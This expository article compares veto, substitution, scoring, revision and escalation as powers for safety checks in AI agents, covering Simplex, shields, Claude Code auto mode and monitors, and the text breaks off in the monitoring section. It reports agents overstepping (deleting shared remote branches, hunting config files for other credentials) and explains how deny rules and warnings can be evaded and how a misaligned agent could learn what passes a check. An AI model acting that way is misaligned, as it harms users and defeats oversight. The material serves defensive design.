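# Veto, override or negotiation: how much power to give a safety check inside an AI agent

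## What a safety check inside an agent does

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions, such as shell commands, payments, emails or robot arm movements, and other software carries them out. In most current agents the model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A wrong action can wipe a database or send money to the wrong person, so designers often add a safety check. This is a component, separate from the part that plans, that examines a proposed action before it takes effect or while it runs.

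Designers disagree about how much power to give the safety check. Some let it block an action or substitute a safer one. Others want it only to rate the risk. The check can also return the action to the agent with an objection, or hand the decision to a person.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools to form a prompt. The model reads the prompt, plans, and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the prompt, then the model reads the prompt again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. One user request can take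 hundreds of rounds.

The model writes out each action it proposes, and the harness performs it on the computer. The most obvious place for a check is between these two steps.

A check can also run earlier, on what the agent reads. It usually looks for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a file or web page that are meant to divert the agent from its user's task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a scan. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the scan leaves a suspicious passage in place and adds a warning that the model reads with it.

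A check can also examine the result of an action, later in the loop. The toolkit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lets developers check a tool's output as well as its inputs, and redact the agent's final answer before it leaves the system. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that can fire before an agent acts, after its surroundings change, or when it declares its task finished. A check on the result can catch leaked information before it leaves the system, but it can't restore a deleted file. The debate over how much power to give a check is therefore mostly about the check on the proposed action.

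Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write that check as a function:

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent proposes at step $t$, $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, $u$ is the user's request and $T$ is the description of the available tools. The output $y_t$ is a label, which in their scheme can be safe, controversial or unsafe. Designers sometimes withhold part of the input. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a check for Google's browser agent that receives only metadata about the proposed action and no raw web content, so that a malicious page can't poison the check directly. This also leaves the check with less context.

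### One request, five powers

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents went too far, and used it when building auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies on their own machine.

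Suppose the harness holds that command and has not yet run it. What happens next depends on the power of the check.

With a **veto**, the check can stop the action whatever the agent decides, so the command doesn't run and the shared branches survive. A bare veto gives the agent no hint about what to do instead, and in some designs it ends the task.

Under **substitution**, the check carries out a safe action in place of the one the agent proposed. For example, it might run a command that only lists the old branches. The idea predates language-model agents. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a game-playing agent and, whenever it chose a catastrophic move, sent a safe move to the game instead.

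A **score** is a number or label for how risky an action is. *AgentTrust* (2026) prompts a model to rate an action's data exposure, system impact, credential risk and scope creep, and to judge how easily someone could reverse it, from "easy" to "impossible". The branch deletion ought to rate badly on several of these. If the check only scores actions, though, the command still runs and the rating goes into a log.

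A score affects what the agent does only when the designer attaches a rule to it. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the model labels each call safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the software converts that label to a fixed score of 0.15, 0.55 or 0.85, so the scores are less precise than they look. A call that scores 0.15 runs, one that scores 0.55 goes to a further check, and one that scores 0.85 does not run.

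In **revision**, the check returns the action with reasons, the agent proposes another, and the check examines that one too. For example, if the check objects that the user never mentioned the shared server, the agent could propose deleting only local branches. The Chrome check that Parker describes works this way, rejecting an action and giving the planning model feedback for a new plan. Mou and colleagues contrast this approach with "detect-and-abort" designs, in which one suspicious step ends the whole job, including the legitimate part.

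**Escalation** passes the decision to a person or a second reviewer. The run pauses, and the user sees the delete command and approves or rejects it. In OpenAI's toolkit, the harness can save the state of the paused run, so it can resume where it stopped even if the answer comes much later.

One system can use several of these powers, so a designer can choose a different one for each kind of action. A rule in AgentSpec names a triggering event, some conditions and an enforcement. The enforcement can stop the agent, run a predefined action, have the model reconsider or ask the user, which covers most of the list above. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a money transfer goes through if the recipient is a family member and otherwise waits for the user's confirmation.

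### Waiting and overriding

Two questions separate the powers from one another: does the action wait for the verdict, and who may override it?

Waiting for a safety check slows the agent down. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, measured 1.57 seconds per step for their check, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds. A simpler check that returned only a safe-or-unsafe label took 0.15 seconds. OpenAI lets developers run a check on the user's request in parallel with the agent, and recommends this where speed matters more than avoiding speculative work. This would be a poor choice for the branch deletion, since a verdict that arrived two seconds late would come after the branches were gone. But an agent can run a check in parallel and still wait for the verdict before acting. Chrome's detector for prompt injection runs while the planning model is computing, and can still prevent the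 resulting action.

An override sets aside the check's verdict, and either the agent or a person may have the right to do it. For example, GitHub, a service that hosts shared code, lets only users with a bypass permission delete a branch protected by its "restrict deletions" rule (*Available rules for rulesets*). Anthropic made some verdicts harder to override. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the automated check should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

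| Power | Does the action wait? | Who may override the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes | Never the agent; a person, if the designer allows it |
| Substitution | Yes, and a different action runs | Never the agent; a person, if the designer allows it |
| Score | Only if another component waits for the score | The agent, simply by going ahead |
| Revision | Yes, until a proposal passes | Never the agent, because each new proposal faces the check |
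| Escalation | Yes, until someone answers | The person or second reviewer who decides |

The word "override" has another use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a supervisor who overrides an agent, for example to keep a self-driving car on the road. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also refers to decisions that a human can override. Both papers use the word for substitution, where the supervisor sets aside the agent's choice, whereas above it means that someone sets aside the check's verdict.

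Langlois and Everitt formalize the safety check as a supervisor that can change the agent's actions. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The action carried out follows a different distribution, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which depends on both the policy and the supervisor's intervention. Without a supervisor, the two distributions are equal.

### Two kinds of error

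A check can go wrong in two directions. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose the check gives each action a risk score $s$ and blocks everything at or above a threshold $t$. Then:

$$\text{FPR}(t) = \Pr(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{FNR}(t) = \Pr(s < t \mid \text{harmful})$$

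Lowering $t$ adds actions to the blocked set and removes none, so the false negative rate falls or stays the same, and the false positive rate rises or stays the same. Raising $t$ does the reverse. A threshold could bring both rates to zero only if every harmful action scored above every harmless one, and the branch example suggests why that rarely happens. The same delete command is harmless if the user meant the shared branches and harmful if the user meant the local ones, and the command doesn't contain the user's intention.

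Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a human observer's blocking decisions. They set its threshold to let almost no catastrophes through, accepting extra false positives, and only then had it take over from the person. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task.

Chen and colleagues put figures on a similar trade. Their check has three outputs: execute, ask the user, or refuse. If refusal is the most probable output, the check refuses, and no threshold changes that. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two outputs:

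$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

The action runs if $q_E$ reaches a threshold $\tau$; otherwise, the check asks the user a question. Raising $\tau$ leads to more needless questions but fewer actions that run when they should have waited, so a buyer needs both error rates to judge a check. With $\tau = 0.68$, the check asked about 5.05% of the actions that should have run and ran 4.96% of those that needed a question. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model given the same job without special training, asked about only 3.70% of the actions that should have run, but it ran 57.79% of those that needed a question.

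The threshold that minimised the sum of the two errors also varied with the stakes. It was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service.

Better information can reduce both errors at once, but moving a threshold cannot. Anthropic now gives its check the current state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. The check can then distinguish a reset that would destroy work from one that would destroy nothing, even though the commands are identical.

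### Fixed rules and model-based checks

Some checks apply a fixed rule, which returns the same verdict whenever the same conditions hold. GitHub's deletion rule, for example, would have protected the shared branches however the agent interpreted the request, unless the agent was working under an account with the bypass permission. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives an even cruder example, a short script that denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script is fast and easy to audit, but it checks only the command's text, so a program that deletes the same folder by other means would get past it.

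A model-based check uses a trained model to judge the action in context. It can assess whether "clean up" plausibly covers a shared server, which a list of forbidden strings can't do. But it can't guarantee a correct judgment. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success, and that even a small chance of failure may be too much where medical records are at stake. In their example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a work meeting to make room for a user's clinic appointment, then emails the colleagues and names the treatment. A model that screens outgoing mail might miss the sensitive detail or block a harmless message.

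Their proposal sorts rules into four tiers: data flows that the system always blocks, steps that it always requires, data flows that it always permits, and cases that need the user's confirmation. The guarantee covers only what the rules and the data labels specify. If nobody has marked the appointment as private, a rule about private data won't protect it. Many deployed systems combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. In Chrome, as Parker explains, a fixed list of sensitive sites triggers a request for confirmation, while a model judges whether each action serves the user's goal.

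### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials it could use.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared branch as its own.
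- **Prompt injection.** Text planted in something the agent reads redirects it toward an attacker's aim.
- **A goal of its own.** The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its user and developer did not intend.

The branch deletion looks like overeagerness or an honest mistake, but the command would be the same under any of the four explanations. A veto protects the branches whatever the cause, but the cause matters a good deal for powers that rely on the agent's cooperation. An agent that has made a mistake can use the reasons for a rejection to correct its plan, while an agent with a goal of its own could use them to learn what gets past the check.

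The designs differ on four practical questions. The first is how much is lost when the check blocks legitimate work, such as a deletion the user wanted. The second is when the agent and the check get stuck, with every proposal rejected and the task unfinished. The third is whether an agent working under a check learns to avoid harm, to ignore the check, or to get around it. The fourth is what the people responsible can reconstruct, if the branches are deleted anyway, about who proposed the deletion, how the check judged it, and who let it through.

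## The case for a check that can block or replace an action

Supporters of a strong safety check point to harms that can't be repaired. A bank may refuse to reverse a payment, and a deleted branch can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. Logging a risk score doesn't prevent either harm, so supporters want a component that can stop the action before it happens.

Another argument for such a check is that engineers can sometimes prove that a small component works, while nobody knows how to prove that a much larger planning model will always act safely. If the small component makes the final decision on every action, its guarantee covers the whole system. This argument comes from control engineering, the study of how to steer machines automatically, and is about two decades older than agents built on language models.

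### A simple component that guards a complex one

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system switches between a complicated, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one, so it gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, a slow and simple method, always sorts a list correctly. They also have a much faster program that is too complex to verify. They can still use it safely if they restrict it in three ways:

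- The fast program can rearrange the items in the list, but has no means of adding, deleting or changing any.
- When it finishes, a verified routine goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
- If the list is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort does the job instead.

The result is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a human did the sorting.

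This works because confirming that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. The system may have no way to tell whether a command to an aircraft's control surfaces is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the aircraft would remain stable after the command, which is easier. The system rejects the command if it might lead to instability, and otherwise allows it without confirming that it is correct.

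The Boeing 777 uses this kind of design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

Sha also sets out what engineers must verify before relying on such a design. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. The simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible.

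### Filters and backup controllers

Engineers now call this family of methods run time assurance. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) model a machine whose state at step $t$ is $s_t$. A control input $u_t$, such as an accelerator setting, moves the machine to its next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$. The states that satisfy every safety constraint form the admissible set, $S_\varphi$.

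A check that only kept the machine from violating a constraint in the next moment would act too late. A car driving toward a cliff at 20 meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 40 meters to stop. At that speed, 30 meters from the edge, it has not yet violated any constraint, but no control input can keep it from going over.

The check therefore has to keep the car inside a smaller set, the control invariant safe set $S_h$. From every state in this set, at least one available input leads to another state in the set:

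$$S_h \subseteq S_\varphi, \qquad \forall s \in S_h \;\; \exists u \in U : \; f(s,u) \in S_h$$

Hamilton and colleagues give a looser condition, which requires only that the next state be admissible. That would protect the car for only one step. For a car at distance $d$ from the edge, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, the safe set is $d \ge v^2/2b$.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as in this example, or leave it implicit and have the check simulate the backup controller from a given state to see whether the machine would stay admissible throughout. This takes more computing at run time, but engineers don't have to write down a precise safe set, which is hard to do without being overly conservative.

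The Simplex filter passes on the input of the neural network, $u_{\text{NN}}$, for as long as the predicted state $\hat{s}$ stays in the safe set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over with its own input, $u_b$:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{NN}} & \text{if } \hat{s}(s, u_{\text{NN}}) \in S_h \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the car, the backup controller could be full braking. It would cut in just before the remaining distance fell below the stopping distance.

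The minimal-change filter, which Hamilton and colleagues call an active set-invariance filter, looks for the safe input closest to the one that the network proposed:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{NN}} - u \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(s,u) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i$$

The functions $BC_i$ are barrier constraints, which keep the machine inside the safe set. This filter might ease off the accelerator where the Simplex filter would brake hard, but it has to solve an optimization problem at every step.

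Both filters use substitution because a moving machine needs some input at every moment. If an aircraft's check blocked a command without replacing it, nothing would be controlling the aircraft. In software, a veto alone is often enough. If a check blocks the deletion of the shared branches, they stay where they are. The exception is a task that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a live database from one server to another.

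### How to compute a shield

A shield applies the same idea to rules about sequences of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a rule and an abstraction. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the level always stays below 100". The abstraction is a simplified model of the agent's surroundings with a finite number of states. It can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything relevant that the real surroundings might do.

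A program combines the rule and the abstraction into a two-player game. One player picks the agent's actions, and the opponent picks any event that the abstraction allows. The opponent wins if the rule is ever broken. The program then finds the winning region $W$, which contains every state from which the agent's side can avoid losing forever. If $\delta(g, l, a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in game state $g$ after observation $l$, the safe actions are:

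$$A_{\text{safe}}(g,l) = \{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-liter hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out each second. The rule requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 liters. It also requires the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

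The shield has to assume the worst flows that the abstraction allows, which are 2 liters in and none out each second when the valve is open, and 1 liter out each second when it is closed.

| Action | Level now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | Allowed |
| Open the valve | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | Blocked |
| Close the valve | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Allowed |
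| Close the valve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Blocked |

The program finds these limits by working backwards from failure. Suppose the tank is at 98 liters and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The level could reach 100, so the program marks this state as unsafe. It then marks the state where the tank is at 96 liters and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because that state can lead to the first. Opening the valve at 94 liters can lead to the 96-liter state, so the shield blocks it.

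If the valve closes when the tank is down to 4 liters, at least 1 liter remains after the three seconds. The valve can then reopen, and the inflow of at least 1 liter per second is enough to match the greatest outflow.

Whether an action is safe depends on the water level and the valve's history. At 95 liters, a valve that is already open can safely stay open for another second, but a closed valve can't safely open, because it would then have to stay open for three seconds. The full game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for it in less than a second.

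The paper describes two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield comes before the agent's choice and offers only safe actions. If the valve is closed at 94 liters, the only action offered is to keep it closed. A post-posed shield comes after the choice and replaces unsafe actions. If the agent chooses to open the valve, the shield closes it instead. This form works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

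Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation under the abstraction. An imprecise abstraction can still make the shield too strict. If the outflow in the real tank never dropped below 1 liter per second, opening the valve at 94 liters would be harmless, but a shield whose abstraction allowed a lower outflow would still block it.

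One of their experiments supports the claim that the guard can be much simpler than the agent. The agent played *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, using a deep neural network that took screen images as input. The rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it to surface when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. To enforce this rule, the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers. The shielded agent never broke the rule.

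### The ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a blocking check for robots that can kill, called an "ethical governor" after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the robot's controller and the parts that act. When the controller proposes an unethical use of force, the governor replaces it with an acceptable response or with no response. It also warns the operator and notifies the robot's planner, which can then make a new plan.

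The governor works from written constraints, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. One prohibition, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The robot may fire only if all of these conditions hold:

- It has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No prohibition applies.
- At least one obligation requires it to fire.
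- The governor can find a weapon and a way of using it that keep the harm to bystanders in proportion to the military need.

This is stricter than a list of forbidden actions because the robot also needs an obligation before it can fire. If the author of the rules forgets a prohibition, the robot still can't fire without an obligation, and a forgotten obligation makes it hold its fire.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that the robot must never set the rules aside on its own, because it would then be unclear who was responsible. A human commander could override them, but only when facing what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe". The system would have to warn the commander of the consequences, and the commander would have to accept responsibility explicitly. Even without an override, the operator has to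 read every obligation that authorizes lethal force and accept each one with a checkbox before the mission starts.

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the governor and tested it in simulation. The design assumes that the robot can reliably tell a legitimate target from a civilian one, an ability they concede was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Good rules can't make up for misidentified targets. If the robot mistakes a museum for a barracks, the governor won't apply the prohibition on attacking cultural property.

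### Vetoes without a proof

A coding agent usually has nothing like the water tank model, but developers still block its actions with several kinds of veto that offer different degrees of certainty.

The bluntest check is a deny rule, which blocks any tool call that matches a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation recommends deny rules for actions that must never run. Claude Code applies them before the model-based check evaluates the action, and users can't override rules that their organization sets centrally.

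The model-based check runs next. It follows instructions written in ordinary English, which Anthropic ranks by precedence. Hard denies come first and allow no exceptions. Soft denies cover destructive actions such as deploying to production or a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. An organization can write exceptions to soft denies, and the user can lift one by asking for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" had not clearly authorized it to delete branches on a shared server.

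Like the script that blocks "rm -rf", a deny rule matches only the command's text, so it can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic warns that rules requiring the user's approval have the same gap. For example, a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the command when an option comes between the two words. A hard deny doesn't depend on the wording and is unconditional once the model has detected the forbidden action, but it has no effect if the model fails to detect, for instance, that a command sends out a password.

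A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system or the network blocks access to anything outside a permitted set, so it doesn't need to interpret commands. The agent can't delete a folder outside that set, however unusual the command it uses. Sha's restriction on the sorting program works the same way, because the program has no means of deleting an item. But a sandbox can't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones, so an agent that needs to delete some remote branches for its work can also delete the wrong ones.

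All of these vetoes depend on Sha's requirement that the complex component be unable to corrupt the simple one. Anthropic's check, for example, ignores any auto mode settings stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise contain exceptions for its own commands.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more mathematical veto in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their check considers many hypotheses about how the world works and weighs them by the evidence. It rejects an action when a cautious bound on the probability of harm passes a threshold. In a simplified form, with $\mathcal{T}$ as the set of hypotheses that remain plausible and $\varepsilon$ as the threshold, the check blocks action $a$ if:

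$$\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau) > \varepsilon$$

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Based on the evidence, there is a 90% probability that the folder holds temporary files, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% probability that it holds the only copy of the user's data, in which case the chance of harm is 90%. With a threshold of 20%, a check that used the average risk of about 9% would allow the deletion, while a check that used the cautious bound of 90% would block it.

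The bound is reliable only if the true explanation, or something close to it, is among the plausible hypotheses. Adding hypotheses makes that more likely, but it also blocks more actions, because one alarming hypothesis is enough for a veto.

### Where the guarantee ends

A shield's guarantee holds only if the world behaves as its model allows. If the inflow of the real tank could reach 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters might bring the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by having the agent's side win automatically if the surroundings do something the model rules out.

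Nor does the guarantee cover anything that the written rule leaves out, such as the temperature of the water in the tank.

Open-ended software tasks seldom come with a good model or a complete rule. A sensible rule for the branch example would be "never delete a branch that a colleague still needs", but the repository contains no reliable record of what colleagues need. The model would also grow quickly, since just tracking which of 50 branches still exist takes $2^{50}$ states, or about a million billion, compared with 602 for the tank. And some actions have no backup controller. For example, no command can recall an email that someone has already read.

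Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) consider what to do when nobody can write the rule beforehand in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*. Their shield starts as an empty table. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the agent adds that action and the state in which it occurred to the table, and the shield blocks the combination from then on. Agents can share the table, so after one self-driving car has a collision, the shield could stop the rest of the fleet from repeating the mistake.

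This weakens the original case for a veto, because each kind of catastrophe has to happen once before the check can block it. The method also depends on knowing which action was to blame. If a car enters a stretch of road where a crash is unavoidable, the action to blame is entering it, rather than the last turn of the wheel. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is given this information, and suggest that it could come from a simulator or accident investigators. They also assume that the same states recur, which is seldom true for a coding agent. A trained classifier could generalize to new states, but it could also block harmless actions and allow mistakes it had previously blocked.

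### The reply, and the cost of building a shield

Supporters of a veto can accept all of this and reply that the guarantee doesn't have to cover the whole task. Sha separates critical properties, which engineers must verify, from desirable ones, which they can leave to the complex component. A check that protects the shared branches is useful even if it doesn't assess the quality of the agent's code. It may not need $2^{50}$ states either, because if the rule is that no remote branch may disappear, the check only has to recognize deletions.

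Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that if the safety of an action depends on the situation, any method that blocks unsafe actions needs at least a rough account of which actions are unsafe in which situations. A language model that judges commands must rely on such an account too, but nobody can read that account or prove anything about it.

The practical objection to shields has been that they are hard to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library meant to make this easier. Users of the researchers' earlier tool had to extract the shield from its output and connect it to their training software by hand. With TempestPy, they supply a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and can add the resulting shield to a standard training program in a few lines of code.

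Their shields also work where perfect safety is impossible. The risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; P^{\min}_{\text{violation}}(s')$$

The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below the threshold. If none qualifies, it allows only the least risky action. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the agent farther from the edge, and it seldom fell in. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

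The threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk can grow over a long run. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A threshold that seems strict for a single action may be far too loose for a coding agent that takes hundreds.

TempestPy does not remove the hardest part of the work, which is building the model. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds. For anything else, someone has to write the model in a specialist language, along with a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. An error in either could invalidate the guarantee. The software also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact method.

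For coding agents, the case for blocking checks is therefore strongest at boundaries that somebody already maintains, such as a list of protected branches or production servers. A fixed rule can guard such a boundary without a model of the user's intentions. For actions inside the boundary, a veto has to rely on a model's judgment, and the argument from proof no longer supports it.

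## The case for a check that only scores

A check that relies on a model's judgment starts by estimating risk, and a veto reduces that estimate to a yes or no. Supporters of scoring want to keep the estimate. Suppose a check puts the chance of harm at 2% for one command and 90% for another. A veto that blocks everything above 1% would block both, but a reviewer who sees the scores knows which one to look into first.

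A veto that judges each action separately also lets small risks build up over a long run. A component that keeps each action's risk score can combine them and raise an alarm before the total gets too high.

A check that returns a score also lets the customer, who will have to answer for a deleted database, set the threshold. The company that sells the check doesn't know how much harm a mistake would do to each customer, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best threshold for a password manager was about twice the one for a ticketing service. Before adopting a stricter threshold, the customer can use a log of past scores to count how many of last month's actions it would have blocked.

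A wrong score doesn't stop legitimate work. If the check gives a harmless command a score of 90%, the command still runs, and a reviewer spends a few minutes looking into it.

Designers use scores as a penalty during training, as a warning that the agent reads, and as a flag for people to review later.

### A penalty in training

During training, a check can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. Researchers often state the aim as a constrained Markov decision process, in which, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the agent has a reward for the task and a separate cost for safety. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, and $d$ for the cost that the designer will tolerate:

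$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The Lagrangian of this problem moves the limit into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, \bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes $L$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimizes it. The multiplier is the agent's penalty for each unit of cost above $d$.

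A penalty doesn't forbid any action. Suppose $d$ is zero, a harmful action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the safe alternative has a reward and cost of 0. The harmful action is then worth $10 - \lambda$ and the safe one is worth 0, so the agent takes the harmful action whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 10. A multiplier of 11 deters it, but the agent would still take a harmful action with a reward of 12 and the same cost.

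The simplest designs fix the weight of the safety penalty in advance. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) writes the penalized reward as $r - \beta\,[h]_+$, where $h$ measures how far the machine has gone into an unsafe state and $[h]_+$ is zero as long as it stays out. The paper notes that a small weight $\beta$ can permit violations, while a large one can make the agent overcautious.

Other designs adjust the price during training, raising it when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. In the example above, suppose the designer sets the limit $d$ at 0.5. At a price of 9 the agent always takes the harmful action, so its cost is 1 and the price goes up. Once the price passes 10 the agent never takes it, so its cost drops to 0 and the price comes down. The price can swing around 10 indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of training as unstable.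 The constraint also applies to the average cost, so an agent that takes the harmful action every other time is within its limit.

Their alternative takes safety out of the agent's reward and puts it in a filter that corrects actions, much like the minimal-change filter in run time assurance. In simulation, a humanoid robot that had to walk without touching a protected region reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. This is evidence for substituting safer actions rather than penalizing unsafe ones, but the filter relies on a graded score, a neural network's prediction of the worst harm that will follow each action. When no safe action exists, the filter uses this score to move toward the action with the least predicted harm, whereas a yes-or-no check would reject every action and give no basis for choosing. For example, after a hard push, the robot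 gives up its balance and falls away from the person next to it.

A penalty is reasonable for damage that a designer would accept in small amounts. For example, a small penalty for every switch might have limited wear on the water tank's valve just as well as a fixed rule. But few people would want to let an agent delete a customer's records whenever the gain exceeded a set penalty.

### A warning in the agent's context

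A check can also show its score, or a sentence based on it, to the agent. Claude Code's scan for prompt injections works this way. It leaves a suspicious passage in place but warns the agent to treat the passage as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

A check that only scores suits material that is both suspicious and useful. For example, a web page about computer security may quote a prompt injection, and an agent researching the subject needs that page. If the check removed the page because of a false positive, the agent would lose information and might not know it. If the check only adds a warning, a false positive gives the agent one extra sentence to read.

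Claude Code also uses a warning when one agent delegates part of a job to another, called a subagent. Before the subagent starts, a check can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the check reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the history looks bad, the check attaches a security warning to the results but doesn't discard them. By then the subagent may have done an hour of work, most of it probably sound, and discarding the results on a false alarm would waste that work.

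An agent can read a warning and carry on, and a hijacked agent may well do so. In some experiments, agents that received only a rating did worse than agents that also received reasons, which is part of the case for revision.

Anthropic therefore backs the warning with a veto. The check on Claude Code's actions never sees the web page, so text on the page can't persuade it directly. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. If the warning alone defeated half of all injections, the two together would let through a little under 3%. This assumes that injections that get past the warning are no more likely than others to get past the check, but an attacker would try to write injections that get past both.

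### A monitor that flags runs for review

The third use does not interfere with the agent. A monitor reads what the agent did, scores it, and passes the worst cases to people. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, so its value depends on what happens after the monitor flags a case.

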